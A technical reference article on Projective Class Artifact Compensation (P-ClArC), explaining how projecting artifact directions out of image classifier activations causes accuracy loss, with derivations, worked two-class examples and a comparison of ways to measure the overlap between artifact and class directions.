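# Overlap between artifact directions and class directions as a predictor of accuracy loss when artifacts are projected out

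## What does projecting out an artifact do to a trained classifier?

Projecting out an artifact is a way to correct a trained image classifier. An artifact is an image feature that correlates with a class in the training data but should not decide the prediction, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion or a timestamp in the corner of a photograph. In a neural network, such a feature often corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in the network's activation space. The correction sets every image to the same position along that direction, so the classifier can no longer use it to detect the artifact. This takes little compute and needs no retraining. It can also lower accuracy on images that never contained the artifact, because features the classifier legitimately needs may lie partly along the same direction. Researchers have proposed the angle between the artifact and class directions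 as an explanation for this loss, but whether the angle also predicts the size of the loss is less settled.

### Shortcut learning

When several cues in an image predict the label, a network tends to learn the ones that are easiest to fit. This is called shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, when the easy cue has no causal link to the right answer. The second name comes from a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several cases, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. Ordinary testing seldom exposes the fault, because the test images usually come from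 the same collection as the training images and contain the same correlation.

Skin cancer detection is a well-studied example. Researchers train classifiers on photographs of skin lesions published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 of these images and found colourful band-aids in about half of the benign ones and none of the malignant ones. The network learned to treat a band-aid as evidence for "benign", although it has no bearing on whether the lesion next to it is cancer. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that band-aids also correlate with the class "NV" (melanocytic nevus, the common mole) in ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 images in eight diagnostic classes.

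Studies differ in how heavily their networks appear to rely on band-aids. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an uncorrected network misclassified half of the benign images in a test without band-aids. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) also reports that standard networks lose accuracy on non-cancerous images without band-aids. Rieger and colleagues' results seem milder, but they used AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks malignant images above benign ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). On test images without band-aids, their ordinary network reached 0.87, and a network that had never seen a band-aid in training reached 0.88. These results may be compatible with the others. If the absence of a band-aid raises every image's malignancy score, many benign images cross the decision threshold while the ranking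 stays nearly intact. None of these tests on the original photographs covers a malignant lesion with a band-aid beside it, the case a doctor would worry about most, because the data contain no such image.

### Activations, the head and concept activation vectors

A network processes an image in layers and can be split in two at any of them. The first part turns the image into a vector of numbers, called the activation. The second part, called the head, turns the activation into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, and the head divides that space into regions, one for each class.

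A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in this space that points from examples without a concept to examples with it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept that humans can name, such as stripes. To compute a CAV, they passed images with the concept and images without it through the first part of the network, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two resulting clouds of points. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the separating plane. This version is a filter vector; the main alternative, a pattern vector, is the difference between the means of the two clouds. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses CAVs as directions to delete.

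The quality of a CAV depends on the examples used to compute it. All the band-aids in the ISIC selection appear next to benign lesions, so comparing band-aid images with all the other images would partly compare benign lesions with malignant ones, and the resulting vector would point partly towards "benign". Delzer and Bender therefore advise taking both sets from the same class. Even a tightly controlled comparison can capture more than the artifact. When Bareeva and colleagues placed a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds, the box sometimes covered the beak, so the change in the activation reflected both the added box and the hidden beak. They computed the CAV from many image pairs to reduce this effect.

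### The projection

Anders and colleagues named their deletion method Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. Let a be the activation of an image, v the artifact's CAV scaled to length 1, and z the reference point, which is the mean activation of artifact-free examples. P-ClArC replaces a with

a' = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The difference a − z is the displacement of this image's activation from the average activation of artifact-free images. Multiplying it by vᵀ gives a single number, its component along v. Multiplying that number by v gives a vector, which the formula subtracts from the activation. Afterwards, vᵀa' equals vᵀz for every image, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula as the smallest change to the activation that achieves this.

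In a hypothetical network whose activations have only two numbers, an artifact raises the first number, so the artifact direction is v = (1, 0). Artifact-free images have a mean activation of z = (1, 3), and an image with a band-aid has the activation a = (5, 2).

- The displacement is a − z = (4, −1).
- Its part along v is vᵀ(a − z) = 4.
- The corrected activation is a' = (5, 2) − 4 · (1, 0) = (1, 2).

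The first number has dropped from 5 to 1, the artifact-free average. The second number has stayed at 2 instead of moving towards the average of 3, because the correction acts only along v.

The reference point z matters because a plain projection would set the component along v to zero, a value that artifact-free images in this example do not normally have. Every image would then reach the head with an unusual first number. With z in the formula, a band-aid image instead gets the same component along v as an average image without a band-aid.

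The formula becomes one extra layer between the two parts of the network, and the head stays frozen. The weights that respond to band-aids remain but receive the same input every time, which is why Anders and colleagues describe the method as suppressing the artifact, not unlearning it. Deleting the affected images and retraining is an alternative, but it takes computing time and discards any useful content in those images, which in the skin data would mean losing about half of the benign examples.

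### Two assumptions

P-ClArC makes two assumptions about the network's activations. The first is that adding the artifact to an image moves the activation along v. If it does not, the projection removes the wrong component and the artifact still influences the prediction.

The second assumption is that every other concept lies in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to v. Anders and colleagues call this "a strong assumption". If only the artifact moves an activation along v, all artifact-free images sit at the same position along v, which is also the position of their mean z. For such an image, vᵀ(a − z) is approximately zero, so the formula subtracts approximately nothing and the head returns the same scores as before. In the invented network, the projection leaves an artifact-free image's activation of (1, 6) unchanged.

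Anders and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with points on a plane. Two classes differ only in height, and an artifact shifts some points of one class to the right. A logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) fitted to these points learns a tilted boundary, because sideways position now helps predict the class. P-ClArC moves every point to the same sideways position, so only differences in height can affect how the points are classified. The second assumption holds by construction, because height and sideways position are at right angles and the artifact is the only source of sideways difference between the classes.

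Bareeva and colleagues give an example in which P-ClArC fails. Many photographs of horses come from show jumping, so a classifier can learn to recognise a horse by the hurdle. P-ClArC can suppress this artifact, but the direction for "hurdle" is related to the direction for "stripes", so doing this can also suppress the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse.

Suppose the first number in the invented network's activation now rises with hurdles and also, somewhat less, with stripes. A zebra on open grassland, with no hurdle nearby, has the activation (4, 2), and the network correctly classifies it because of its stripes. The projection sets the first number to 1 whether hurdles or stripes raised it, so the head receives (1, 2), which a plain brown animal might have produced. The head has not changed and still requires a high first number to answer "zebra", so it may well answer "horse".

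Bareeva and colleagues separate two problems in this example. The first is that the CAV for the hurdle may point partly along stripes, so deleting hurdles also deletes some stripes. A cleaner vector might reduce that. The second is that a feature can be a shortcut for one class and proper evidence for another. No vector, however accurate, solves this, because the formula treats all images alike and has no term for the class. Applying the correction only when a detector finds the artifact in the image would avoid correcting the zebra image.

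The evidence is mixed on how often the second assumption holds in trained networks. When Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the average normalised scores on unmodified images changed by at most 0.03 for the two artifacts they examined in this way. But Bareeva and colleagues found considerable variation along v among artifact-free images, both for the computer-generated birds and for ISIC2019, and concluded that the conditions for P-ClArC are rarely met in practice. Delzer and Bender expect problems especially with small datasets, which are normal in medicine.

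### Collateral damage

Collateral damage is the drop in clean accuracy caused by the projection, where clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the artifact. If a classifier gets 80 out of 100 such images right before the projection and 74 after it, the collateral damage is six percentage points. Images with the artifact are excluded because the artifact helps the network recognise the class it is associated with, so part of any drop on those images may only reflect the loss of that shortcut.

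Clean accuracy need not fall. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) note in *From Hope to Safety* that it could in principle rise if the network learns to rely on other features once the artifact is gone. This applies mainly to methods that retrain the network. P-ClArC with a frozen head leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so any improvement would have to come from those weights happening to work better on the changed activations.

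Average accuracy on clean images can also hide losses in particular classes. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to half of the training images of one ImageNet class, the tench (a freshwater fish), and to a few relabelled images from other classes, so that the timestamp became a shortcut for "tench". They then identified the classes whose scores rose strongly when a timestamp appeared in an image, including "digital clock", whose displays also consist of digits. P-ClArC significantly lowered accuracy on clean images of these classes. Over all classes, clean accuracy for the same type of network fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%.

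## How does overlap between directions turn into lost accuracy?

Many image classifiers end in a linear head, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activation's values. For these classifiers, one line of algebra describes the projection's effect on an image and shows what must be true of the network and the images for accuracy to fall. A small two-class example then quantifies the loss.

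### The change in a class score

Let w be the weight vector of one class and b a constant, so that an image with activation a gets the score wᵀa + b. P-ClArC replaces a with a − v vᵀ(a − z), where v is the artifact's CAV and z the reference point. Inserting the new activation and subtracting the old score leaves

change in score = −(wᵀv) · vᵀ(a − z)

The factor wᵀv is the weight the head gives the artifact's direction, and it is the same for every image. The factor vᵀ(a − z) is this image's distance from the reference point along v. Because the change in score is the product of the two, an artifact-free image keeps its score if either factor is zero. Projecting out v can therefore do damage only if the head gives weight to v and artifact-free images differ from one another along v.

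The zebra on open grassland illustrates both factors. Its activation was (4, 2), the reference point was (1, 3) and the hurdle's direction v was (1, 0), so its activation lies 3 units from the reference point along v. If the weight vector for "zebra" is (1, 0) and b is zero, the zebra's score changes by −1 · 3 = −3, from 4 to 1.

A prediction depends on the gaps between class scores, so it can stay the same even when the scores change. For two classes with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the gap changes by −((w₁ − w₂)ᵀv) · vᵀ(a − z). If all classes give v the same weight, every score moves by the same amount and no prediction changes. Otherwise, a prediction flips only if the change is larger than the winning class's lead, so the same overlap can flip borderline predictions without flipping confident ones.

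Anders and colleagues rearrange this algebra to show that projecting the activations is equivalent to swapping the linear head for another one:

w' = w − v(vᵀw)  and  b' = b + (wᵀv)(vᵀz)

The new weight vector has no component along v. The reference point z appears only in the constant b', so changing z shifts the decision boundary without rotating it.

For heads with several layers, Anders and colleagues rely on the fact that common networks are piecewise linear. Activation space divides into regions, and within each region the head behaves like a linear function, with the gradient of the score in place of w. The formula is exact as long as the projection keeps an activation inside its region. A larger change can move the activation into a region with different weights, where the formula is only approximate.

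### An artifact that matters must overlap with the weights

At a linear head with weights w, removing an artifact is only useful if its direction v overlaps with w. If adding the artifact moves an activation by k units along v, it changes the score by k · wᵀv. When wᵀv is zero, the artifact has no effect on the score, so projecting it out loses no accuracy but also corrects nothing.

Projecting out the artifact direction v can therefore help or harm accuracy only if v overlaps with the weights, so this overlap can't be used to distinguish corrections that lose little accuracy from those that lose a lot. The loss depends on the other factor, the position of artifact-free images along v, and is large when these positions carry evidence about the images' class. The relevant overlap is therefore between v and d, the difference between the class means of artifact-free images.

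In an example calculated for this reference, the artifact direction v overlaps with the head's weights but not with d, and projecting it out raises accuracy. Take two equally frequent classes whose artifact-free activations have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each number. The artifact affects only the second number, so v = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to d. Training on images with the artifact has given the head the weight vector w = (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of zero, so the cosine between v and w is 0.6. Before projection, the head classifies 94.5% of artifact-free images correctly, because the second number adds noise to the score. Projecting out v with z = (0, 0) removes this noise and raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, to 97.7%.

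In practice, v is an estimate of the artifact's direction, not the true direction assumed so far. A contaminated estimate, such as a band-aid vector that points partly towards "benign", can overlap with w even when the true direction does not. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a classifier trained to detect grass uses the horns of cows standing on the grass as a clue.

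Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier trained to detect an artifact can also use class features, even when the artifact's own features identify it perfectly and occupy separate numbers in the activation. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the class features also help to separate those examples, giving them some weight widens the margin, so the classifier does this even though its accuracy doesn't improve. The class features need to correlate with the artifact only among the few examples closest to the boundary.

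Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence for a frozen classifier with a two-dimensional example. The classifier predicts a person's profession and ignores gender, but the vector estimated for gender points partly towards profession. After the projection, two people with the same profession and different gender features can receive different predictions, because the projection changes the classifier's effective weights. Let w = (1, 0), so that the head ignores the second number, and let the artifact affect only that number. If the estimated CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the formula for w' gives (0.64, −0.48). The head now gives the artifact a weight of −0.48 instead of 0, and it has lost about a third of its weight on the class feature.

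*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) supports the link between a contaminated vector and collateral damage in image classifiers. It compared P-ClArC using an ordinary CAV for a timestamp with P-ClArC using a CAV made orthogonal to correlated concepts, such as a box that also appeared in the images. The ordinary CAV caused more collateral damage and was worse at suppressing the timestamp.

### Class separation shrinks with the sine of the angle

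The projection affects the separation between classes in a way that depends only on an angle. P-ClArC moves the mean of each class just as it moves any other activation. When one subtracts the two new means, the reference point cancels and the new difference is

d' = d − v(vᵀd)

This is d without its component along v. If θ is the angle between d and v, that component has length |d| cos θ, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of what remains:

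|d'| = |d| sin θ

When the artifact and class directions are at right angles, sin θ is 1 and the class means stay as far apart as they were. As the overlap grows, the separation shrinks slowly at first. A cosine of 0.1 leaves 99.5% of it, and a cosine of 0.3 leaves 95.4%. It then shrinks faster, to 80% at 0.6, 60% at 0.8 and 43.6% at 0.9. The sign of the cosine makes no difference, because the projection removes everything along v, in either direction.

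If d is parallel to v, the two means coincide after the projection. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier then cannot achieve a lower cross-entropy, or any other convex loss, than one that ignores its input. This holds whatever the shape of the two clouds of points, but only for linear classifiers. A head with several layers could still separate the classes if, for example, one cloud were wider than the other.

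Projecting out an artifact direction multiplies the distance between the class means by exactly sin θ, where θ is the angle between the artifact direction and the class direction. The effect on accuracy also depends on the noise. If the noise is equal in all directions, the ratio of separation to noise shrinks by the same factor, but if the noise is correlated, the angle alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost.

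### A worked example with two classes

The following numbers are this reference's own calculation. Two equally frequent classes have artifact-free activations with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The frozen head has weight vector w = (1, 0) and threshold zero, so it predicts the positive class whenever the first coordinate is positive. The artifact's CAV is v = (c, √(1 − c²)), which has cosine c with w. The class difference d points the same way as w here, so c is also the cosine between v and d.

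Before any correction, each class mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary, so the accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Take c = 0.6, so v = (0.6, 0.8), and put the reference point midway between the classes, at z = (0, 0).

- The corrected weight vector is w' = (0.64, −0.48).
- The mean score of the positive class falls from 2 to 1.28.
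- The standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.8, because the projection also removes noise along v.
- The positive mean now lies 1.28 / 0.8 = 1.6 standard deviations from the boundary, and the negative mean is equally far away on the other side. The accuracy is Φ(1.6) = 94.5%.

For any c below 1, the same steps give an accuracy of Φ(2√(1 − c²)), the sine law at work inside the normal distribution.

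Suppose instead that all the artifact-free examples used for the reference point come from the negative class, so that z = (−2, 0). The weight vector w' stays the same, but the constant b' becomes 0.6 · (−1.2) = −0.72, which lowers every score by 0.72. The mean score of the positive class drops further, from 1.28 to 0.56, or 0.7 standard deviations above the boundary, and 75.8% of positive images remain on the correct side. The negative class has a mean score of −2, as it did before the correction, but its scores vary less, so its accuracy rises to 99.4%. Overall accuracy is 87.6%.

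| Cosine c | Angle | Accuracy with z midway | Accuracy with z at the negative mean | Positive class only, z at the negative mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 94.5% | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 88.5% | 58.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 80.8% | 50.1% | 0.2% |

The choice of reference point z hardly affects accuracy at a cosine of 0.3, but changes it by almost 30 percentage points at 0.8. When z is the mean of the negative class, the mean of the positive class reaches the decision boundary at a cosine of about 0.71, and above that the head misclassifies most positive images.

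The cosine determines what fraction of the class separation the correction removes, but the resulting loss of accuracy also depends on how far apart the classes were to begin with. In this example, with z midway and a cosine of 0.8, the classes lose 40% of their separation and accuracy falls by 9.2 points. If the class means were at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the same 40% loss would lower accuracy by only 0.8 points, because the classes would still be well apart. With means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), accuracy would fall by 11.6 points.

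### Deleted information and a shifted boundary

The two accuracy columns separate two effects of the projection. It deletes the information that distinguished the classes along v. It can also shift images across a frozen decision boundary, even when the remaining information would be enough to classify them. At a cosine of 0.8, the deletion lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 88.5%, and the shift lowers it further to 58.7%. For a given original separation and noise level, the loss from deletion depends on the angle between v and d, and the loss from the shift also depends on z.

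The two kinds of damage also have different remedies. In the example, raising the constant b' by 2c² completely undoes the shift and restores the accuracy in the middle column. No new linear head can recover more. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) contains a theorem that makes the same division in general terms. It compares projections that delete the same direction but move the activations to different places. Refitting a linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) then gives identical predictions for all of them, because an invertible linear map connects their outputs. The loss of linear information therefore depends only on which direction was deleted. With a frozen head, where the activations land usually affects the predictions too.

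Anders and colleagues noticed the effect of z in their two-dimensional example, where the artifact is orthogonal to the class difference and no class information is lost. They set z to the mean of the artifact-free examples in the affected class. This leaves the scores of those examples unchanged, as intended, but the corrected boundary lies closer to the affected class than to the other. They mention that using the mean of all examples of that class, with and without the artifact, would move the boundary back towards the middle. The boundary can therefore shift even when v and d don't overlap, because the head's threshold was set partly to accommodate images with the artifact.

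Following good advice about v can lead to a poor choice of z. Delzer and Bender describe the original setting of P-ClArC as one in which the artifact occurs in a single class, and they advise taking the artifact-free examples for computing the CAV from that class too. If the same examples are used to compute the reference point, z is the mean of one class, as in the fourth column of the table. The formula doesn't require this, so one could compute v from one class and z from a balanced set of artifact-free images.

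The theory of Belrose and colleagues gives another candidate for z, the mean of the whole dataset. This is the offset in the correction that changes the activations as little as possible on average. In the worked example the mean is (0, 0), which causes no shift. When the classes are unequal in size, however, the correction that is smallest on average is not necessarily smallest for each class. If nine in ten images were negative, the overall mean would be (−1.6, 0), close to the mean of the negative class, and most of the shift would fall on the rarer positive class. In skin data the rarer class may well be the cancerous one.

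A toy model in the supplement by Bareeva and colleagues shows how projecting out artifacts can move points across a fixed decision boundary. Clean examples of Class 1 have a mean of (0, 8, 0). Two artifacts, both found only in Class 1, move its examples to around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). Class 2 lies around (6, 1, 1). The researchers trained a small neural network on these points, then projected out both artifact directions, which moved a significant number of Class 2 points across the boundary.

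We can estimate from the published means how much of this loss was unavoidable, assuming that both CAVs are mean differences from the clean Class 1 examples. Projecting them out then deletes the second coordinate, which removes a 7-unit difference between the classes. But the class means are still 5.8 units apart, down from 9.3, and a well-placed new linear boundary would classify about 99% of the projected points correctly. On this estimate, the errors come almost entirely from the shift. If z is the clean mean of Class 1, the centre of Class 2 moves from (6, 1, 1) to about (5.8, 8, −0.7), a region where the network had no training examples to constrain its boundary.

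The same research group's experiment with computer-generated birds suggests that a shift of this kind can be severe in a trained image classifier. Bareeva and colleagues inserted a green box into a third of the class-0 training images and relabelled these as class 1, so the network learned to treat the box as evidence for class 1. Clean class-1 images then also had high values along the box's CAV. The artifact-free examples for the CAV all showed class-0 birds, so the reference point was the class-0 mean. Projecting out the box reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1% in ResNet18, a standard image network. The researchers attribute the drop to the network labelling class-1 birds as class 0.

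Their figures suggest that this happened to every class-1 bird. The test set contained 100 birds of each class, and the reported percentages fit a split in which 33 of the class-0 birds had the box and 67 did not. A network that predicts class 0 for all 167 clean images gets 67 right, or 40.1%. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged here over the two classes) would be 28.6%, which is the score they report. The linear formula predicts these one-sided errors when the reference point is at the class-0 mean. Measuring how much class information survived the projection would require refitting the head.

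The clean accuracy of VGG16, an older network, fell from 98.8% to 59.9% (100 out of 167), and its F1 score matches that of a network that always predicts class 1. With the same kind of reference point, the linear formula would predict errors in the other direction. VGG16 has several nonlinear steps after the projected layer, so the projection may have moved activations into regions where the head's effective weights were quite different. Whatever the cause, a head with several layers can turn a shift along v into errors that the cosine and the position of z don't predict.

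Refitting the head would remove the shift, but scores would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same when artifact-free images do not vary along v. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that retraining lacks this guarantee even when removing the artifact destroys no information. The paper studies linear regression with more features than training examples, where the data leave some weights undetermined.

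In Khani and Liang's simplest example, the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the artifact has the value x₁ + αx₂. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it contains no information about the effect of x₂. A model trained without the artifact gives x₂ a weight of zero. A model trained with it splits its weight between x₁ and the artifact, which gives x₂ an implicit weight of α. If α is close to the true value of 2, removing the artifact makes the predictions worse. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen even when the artifact and the correct answer depend on separate features, so that their weight vectors are orthogonal. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy when the head is retrained, because the new weights can be worse even if deleting the direction was harmless.

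## How is the overlap measured in a real network?

The examples so far assumed a known artifact direction v and known class means. With a real network, researchers have to estimate these from images and choose what counts as the class direction. Published work has used class means, differences between class means, and the weights or gradients of the head. Another option is to measure how widely artifact-free images spread along v, without using an angle. These measures can give different results for the same network because each omits something that affects accuracy.

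In the table below, v has length 1, μₖ is the mean activation of the artifact-free images of class k, and z is the reference point.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a class mean | cos(v, μₖ) | Artifact-free images of class k | Whether the class differs from other classes along v |
| Cosine with a difference of class means | cos(v, d), where d = μ₁ − μ₂ | Artifact-free images of both classes | Whether the head uses v to cancel noise |
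| Cosine with the head | cos(v, g), where g is a weight vector or gradient | The head, and images if the head is nonlinear | Whether artifact-free images vary along v |
| Spread along v | Standard deviation of vᵀ(a − z) | Artifact-free images, with labels to tell the classes apart | Whether the head uses v |

### Class means and their differences

Bareeva and colleagues compared v with the mean activation of each class. This needs no access to the head, but the result depends on where the activations happen to have their zero point. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so all class means have entries of zero or more and point in broadly the same direction. If μ is the mean over all classes, then

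vᵀμₖ = vᵀμ + vᵀ(μₖ − μ)

The term vᵀμ is the same for every class. If it is large, the cosines with all classes rise and fall together, whether or not v separates the classes.

Suppose two equally frequent classes have means (10, 4) and (10, 2). The artifact direction (1, 0) has cosines of 0.93 and 0.98 with these means, but deleting it leaves their difference, (0, 2), intact. Deleting (0, 1) makes the means coincide, although its cosines with them are only 0.37 and 0.20. Centring the means, by subtracting the overall mean (10, 3), makes the cosines reflect the harm done by each deletion. The centred means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have cosines of 0 with the harmless direction (1, 0) and ±1 with the harmful direction (0, 1).

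A shared component probably had little effect on the cosines that Bareeva and colleagues published for a network with ten bird classes. For each of the ten artifacts, some cosines are positive and some negative, and their average is within 0.07 of zero. A large shared component along v would have shifted all ten of an artifact's cosines in the same direction.

With two classes, the difference between the class means, d = μ₁ − μ₂, removes the component they share. With more classes, one can compute a difference for every pair or use the centred means. Holstege and colleagues use the covariance between the activation and the class label, which points in the same direction as d when there are two classes. When there are more, it consists of the centred class means, each multiplied by the frequency of its class.

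All of these require images without the artifact. Suppose d has length 4 and is orthogonal to v, but half the images of one class contain an artifact that moves the activation 5 units along v. Including those images shifts the class mean by 2.5 units along v, which raises the measured cosine between d and v from 0 to 0.53.

### The head's weights and gradients

The difference between class means describes the images but not how the network uses them. For a linear head, one can compare v with the weight vector w. For a nonlinear head, the gradient of the class score replaces w and varies from image to image.

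This gradient is the basis of a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced together with CAVs. They define the sensitivity of class k to a concept as

S = ∇hₖ(a)ᵀv

where hₖ is the head's score for class k. S is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of class-k images for which S is positive, for example the fraction of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise with more stripes.

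A TCAV score depends on the sign of the overlap, not its size. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that the scale of S is unknown in advance, and that TCAV avoids this problem by using only the signs. With a linear head, S is the same for every image, so a cosine of 0.001 gives the same perfect score as a cosine of 0.9. The accompanying significance test doesn't measure size either. Kim and colleagues recompute the CAV, typically 500 times, with different random comparison images and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. A significant result shows that the sign is stable, which can be true even when the overlap is tiny. Estimating the damage requires the magnitude of S, which replaces wᵀv in the earlier formula for the change in a class score.

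That formula is only approximate if the gradient changes as the activation moves. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) avoids the approximation by moving the activation a finite distance and running the head again. Doing the same for P-ClArC means running the head on projected activations, which measures the damage directly instead of predicting it.

An inaccurate CAV can also produce a misleading sensitivity. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which the classifier has weights (1, −1) and the artifact moves activations along (1, 1), so the artifact has no effect on the score. The example also includes noise at an angle to the artifact. A filter vector tilts away from the noise because that separates the examples better, so its sensitivity, the dot product with the weights, is no longer zero. The pattern vector stays along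 (1, 1) and correctly gives a sensitivity of zero.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) found a similar effect in trained networks. The study varied how often red and triangles occurred together in generated images of coloured, textured shapes. When all combinations were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. Their cosine was slightly positive when only triangles could be red. When red and triangles always occurred together, it approached the cosine between CAVs trained repeatedly for the same concept.

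In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't mention colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't rely on red. They attribute the score to the association between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs. The score is still a useful warning for someone planning a projection, because projecting out the "red" CAV would also remove some evidence for triangles, even if the network ignores red.

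They also found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as two colours of one shape. A CAV for "red" then partly means "not blue", and deleting it also removes information about blue.

### Spread along the artifact direction

P-ClArC assumes that artifact-free images share one position along v. Bareeva and colleagues tested this by plotting the positions of 500 randomly chosen clean images next to those of images with the artifact. For light reflections in the ISIC2019 skin photographs, some clean images with high values showed pale skin or white patches. Looking at the images at the extremes can therefore identify the feature that shares the artifact's direction, which a cosine can't do.

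Spread along v may, however, be noise that has nothing to do with the classes. To separate the two, one can divide the distance between the class means along v by the standard deviation s within each class:

vᵀd / s = |d| cos θ / s

Here θ is the angle between v and d. Unlike the cosine, this ratio depends on scale, but a larger ratio doesn't always come with a larger accuracy loss. In the earlier worked example, moving the class means further apart raised the ratio but reduced the loss.

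### How much overlap arises by chance

Two unrelated directions are rarely orthogonal. In m dimensions, the squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction therefore averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√m. ResNet18 and VGG16 have 512 channels in their last convolutional layer, so the typical size by chance is 0.044. About one random direction in twenty has a cosine above 0.087 or below −0.087.

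The chance level depends on how one turns a layer into a vector. Kim and colleagues count every channel at every position in the image as a separate dimension, so a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels has 25,088 dimensions and a chance level of 0.006. A cosine of 0.04 would be far above chance in that vector, but unremarkable in one with only 512 dimensions, one per channel.

The formula 1/√m usually underestimates the overlap expected by chance in trained networks, because their activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A CAV computed from two random groups of images tends to point along the directions of high variance, and class differences often lie there too. If a share p of the total variance lies along d, the typical cosine between d and such a CAV is roughly √p. A share of 5% gives 0.22, about five times the value for random directions in 512 dimensions. A better baseline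 comes from repeatedly splitting artifact-free images into two random groups and computing a CAV from each split.

It is also useful to compute the artifact's own CAV several times, with different random comparison images each time. Nicolson and colleagues computed 30 CAVs per concept this way in an experiment on melanoma. The variation among the CAVs' cosines with a class direction would show how much a single value depends on the choice of comparison images.

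An overlap of about 1/√m does little harm. By the sine law, projecting out an artifact direction whose cosine with the class direction is 0.044 removes about 0.1% of the distance between the class means. The 1/√m baseline is mainly useful for deciding whether the artifact and the class share a feature.

### Rescaling and whitening

Cosines also depend on the units of the activations. For example, an artifact that moves activations along (1, 1) is orthogonal to a class difference of (1, −1). Multiplying the first number of every activation by 10 and dividing the head's first weight by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the artifact now acts along (10, 1), the class difference is (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. If the original weights are (1, −1), projecting out the artifact changes no score in either version, so a cosine of 0.98 can occur with no loss of accuracy.

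Feature scaling further complicates the use of filter vectors. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying the feature that carries the artifact by some factor divides the corresponding entry of the filter vector by the same factor. In their example, with a factor of 1,000, the filter vector moves away from the artifact's direction while the pattern vector stays aligned with it.

Whitening removes the dependence on units. It transforms the activations so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class and v is a pattern vector, the cosine after whitening is

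cos φ = vᵀΣ⁻¹d / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v · dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear classifier separates them by √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) standard deviations. Deleting v and refitting the classifier multiplies that separation by exactly sin φ. The whitened cosine therefore accounts for the noise, unlike the ordinary cosine.

### A counterexample with correlated noise

The following counterexample is this reference's own calculation. Two equally frequent classes have artifact-free means of (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The noise in the two coordinates has variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The artifact's CAV is v = (0, 1), so its cosine with the difference of class means is 0.

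- The second number alone contains no information about the class, but it helps to estimate the noise in the first.
- The best linear classifier uses this by computing the first number minus 0.8 times the second. This leaves the mean scores at 2 and −2 and lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6.
- The means then lie 2 / 0.6 = 3.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and the accuracy is 99.96%.
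- Deleting v leaves only the first number, with means 2 standard deviations from the boundary. The accuracy is 97.7%.

The error rate has risen about fiftyfold, from 0.04% to 2.3%. The whitened cosine predicts this rise. Its value of −0.8 means that 60% of the separation remains, a drop from 3.33 to 2. A histogram along v would not predict the rise, because both classes have the same distribution there.

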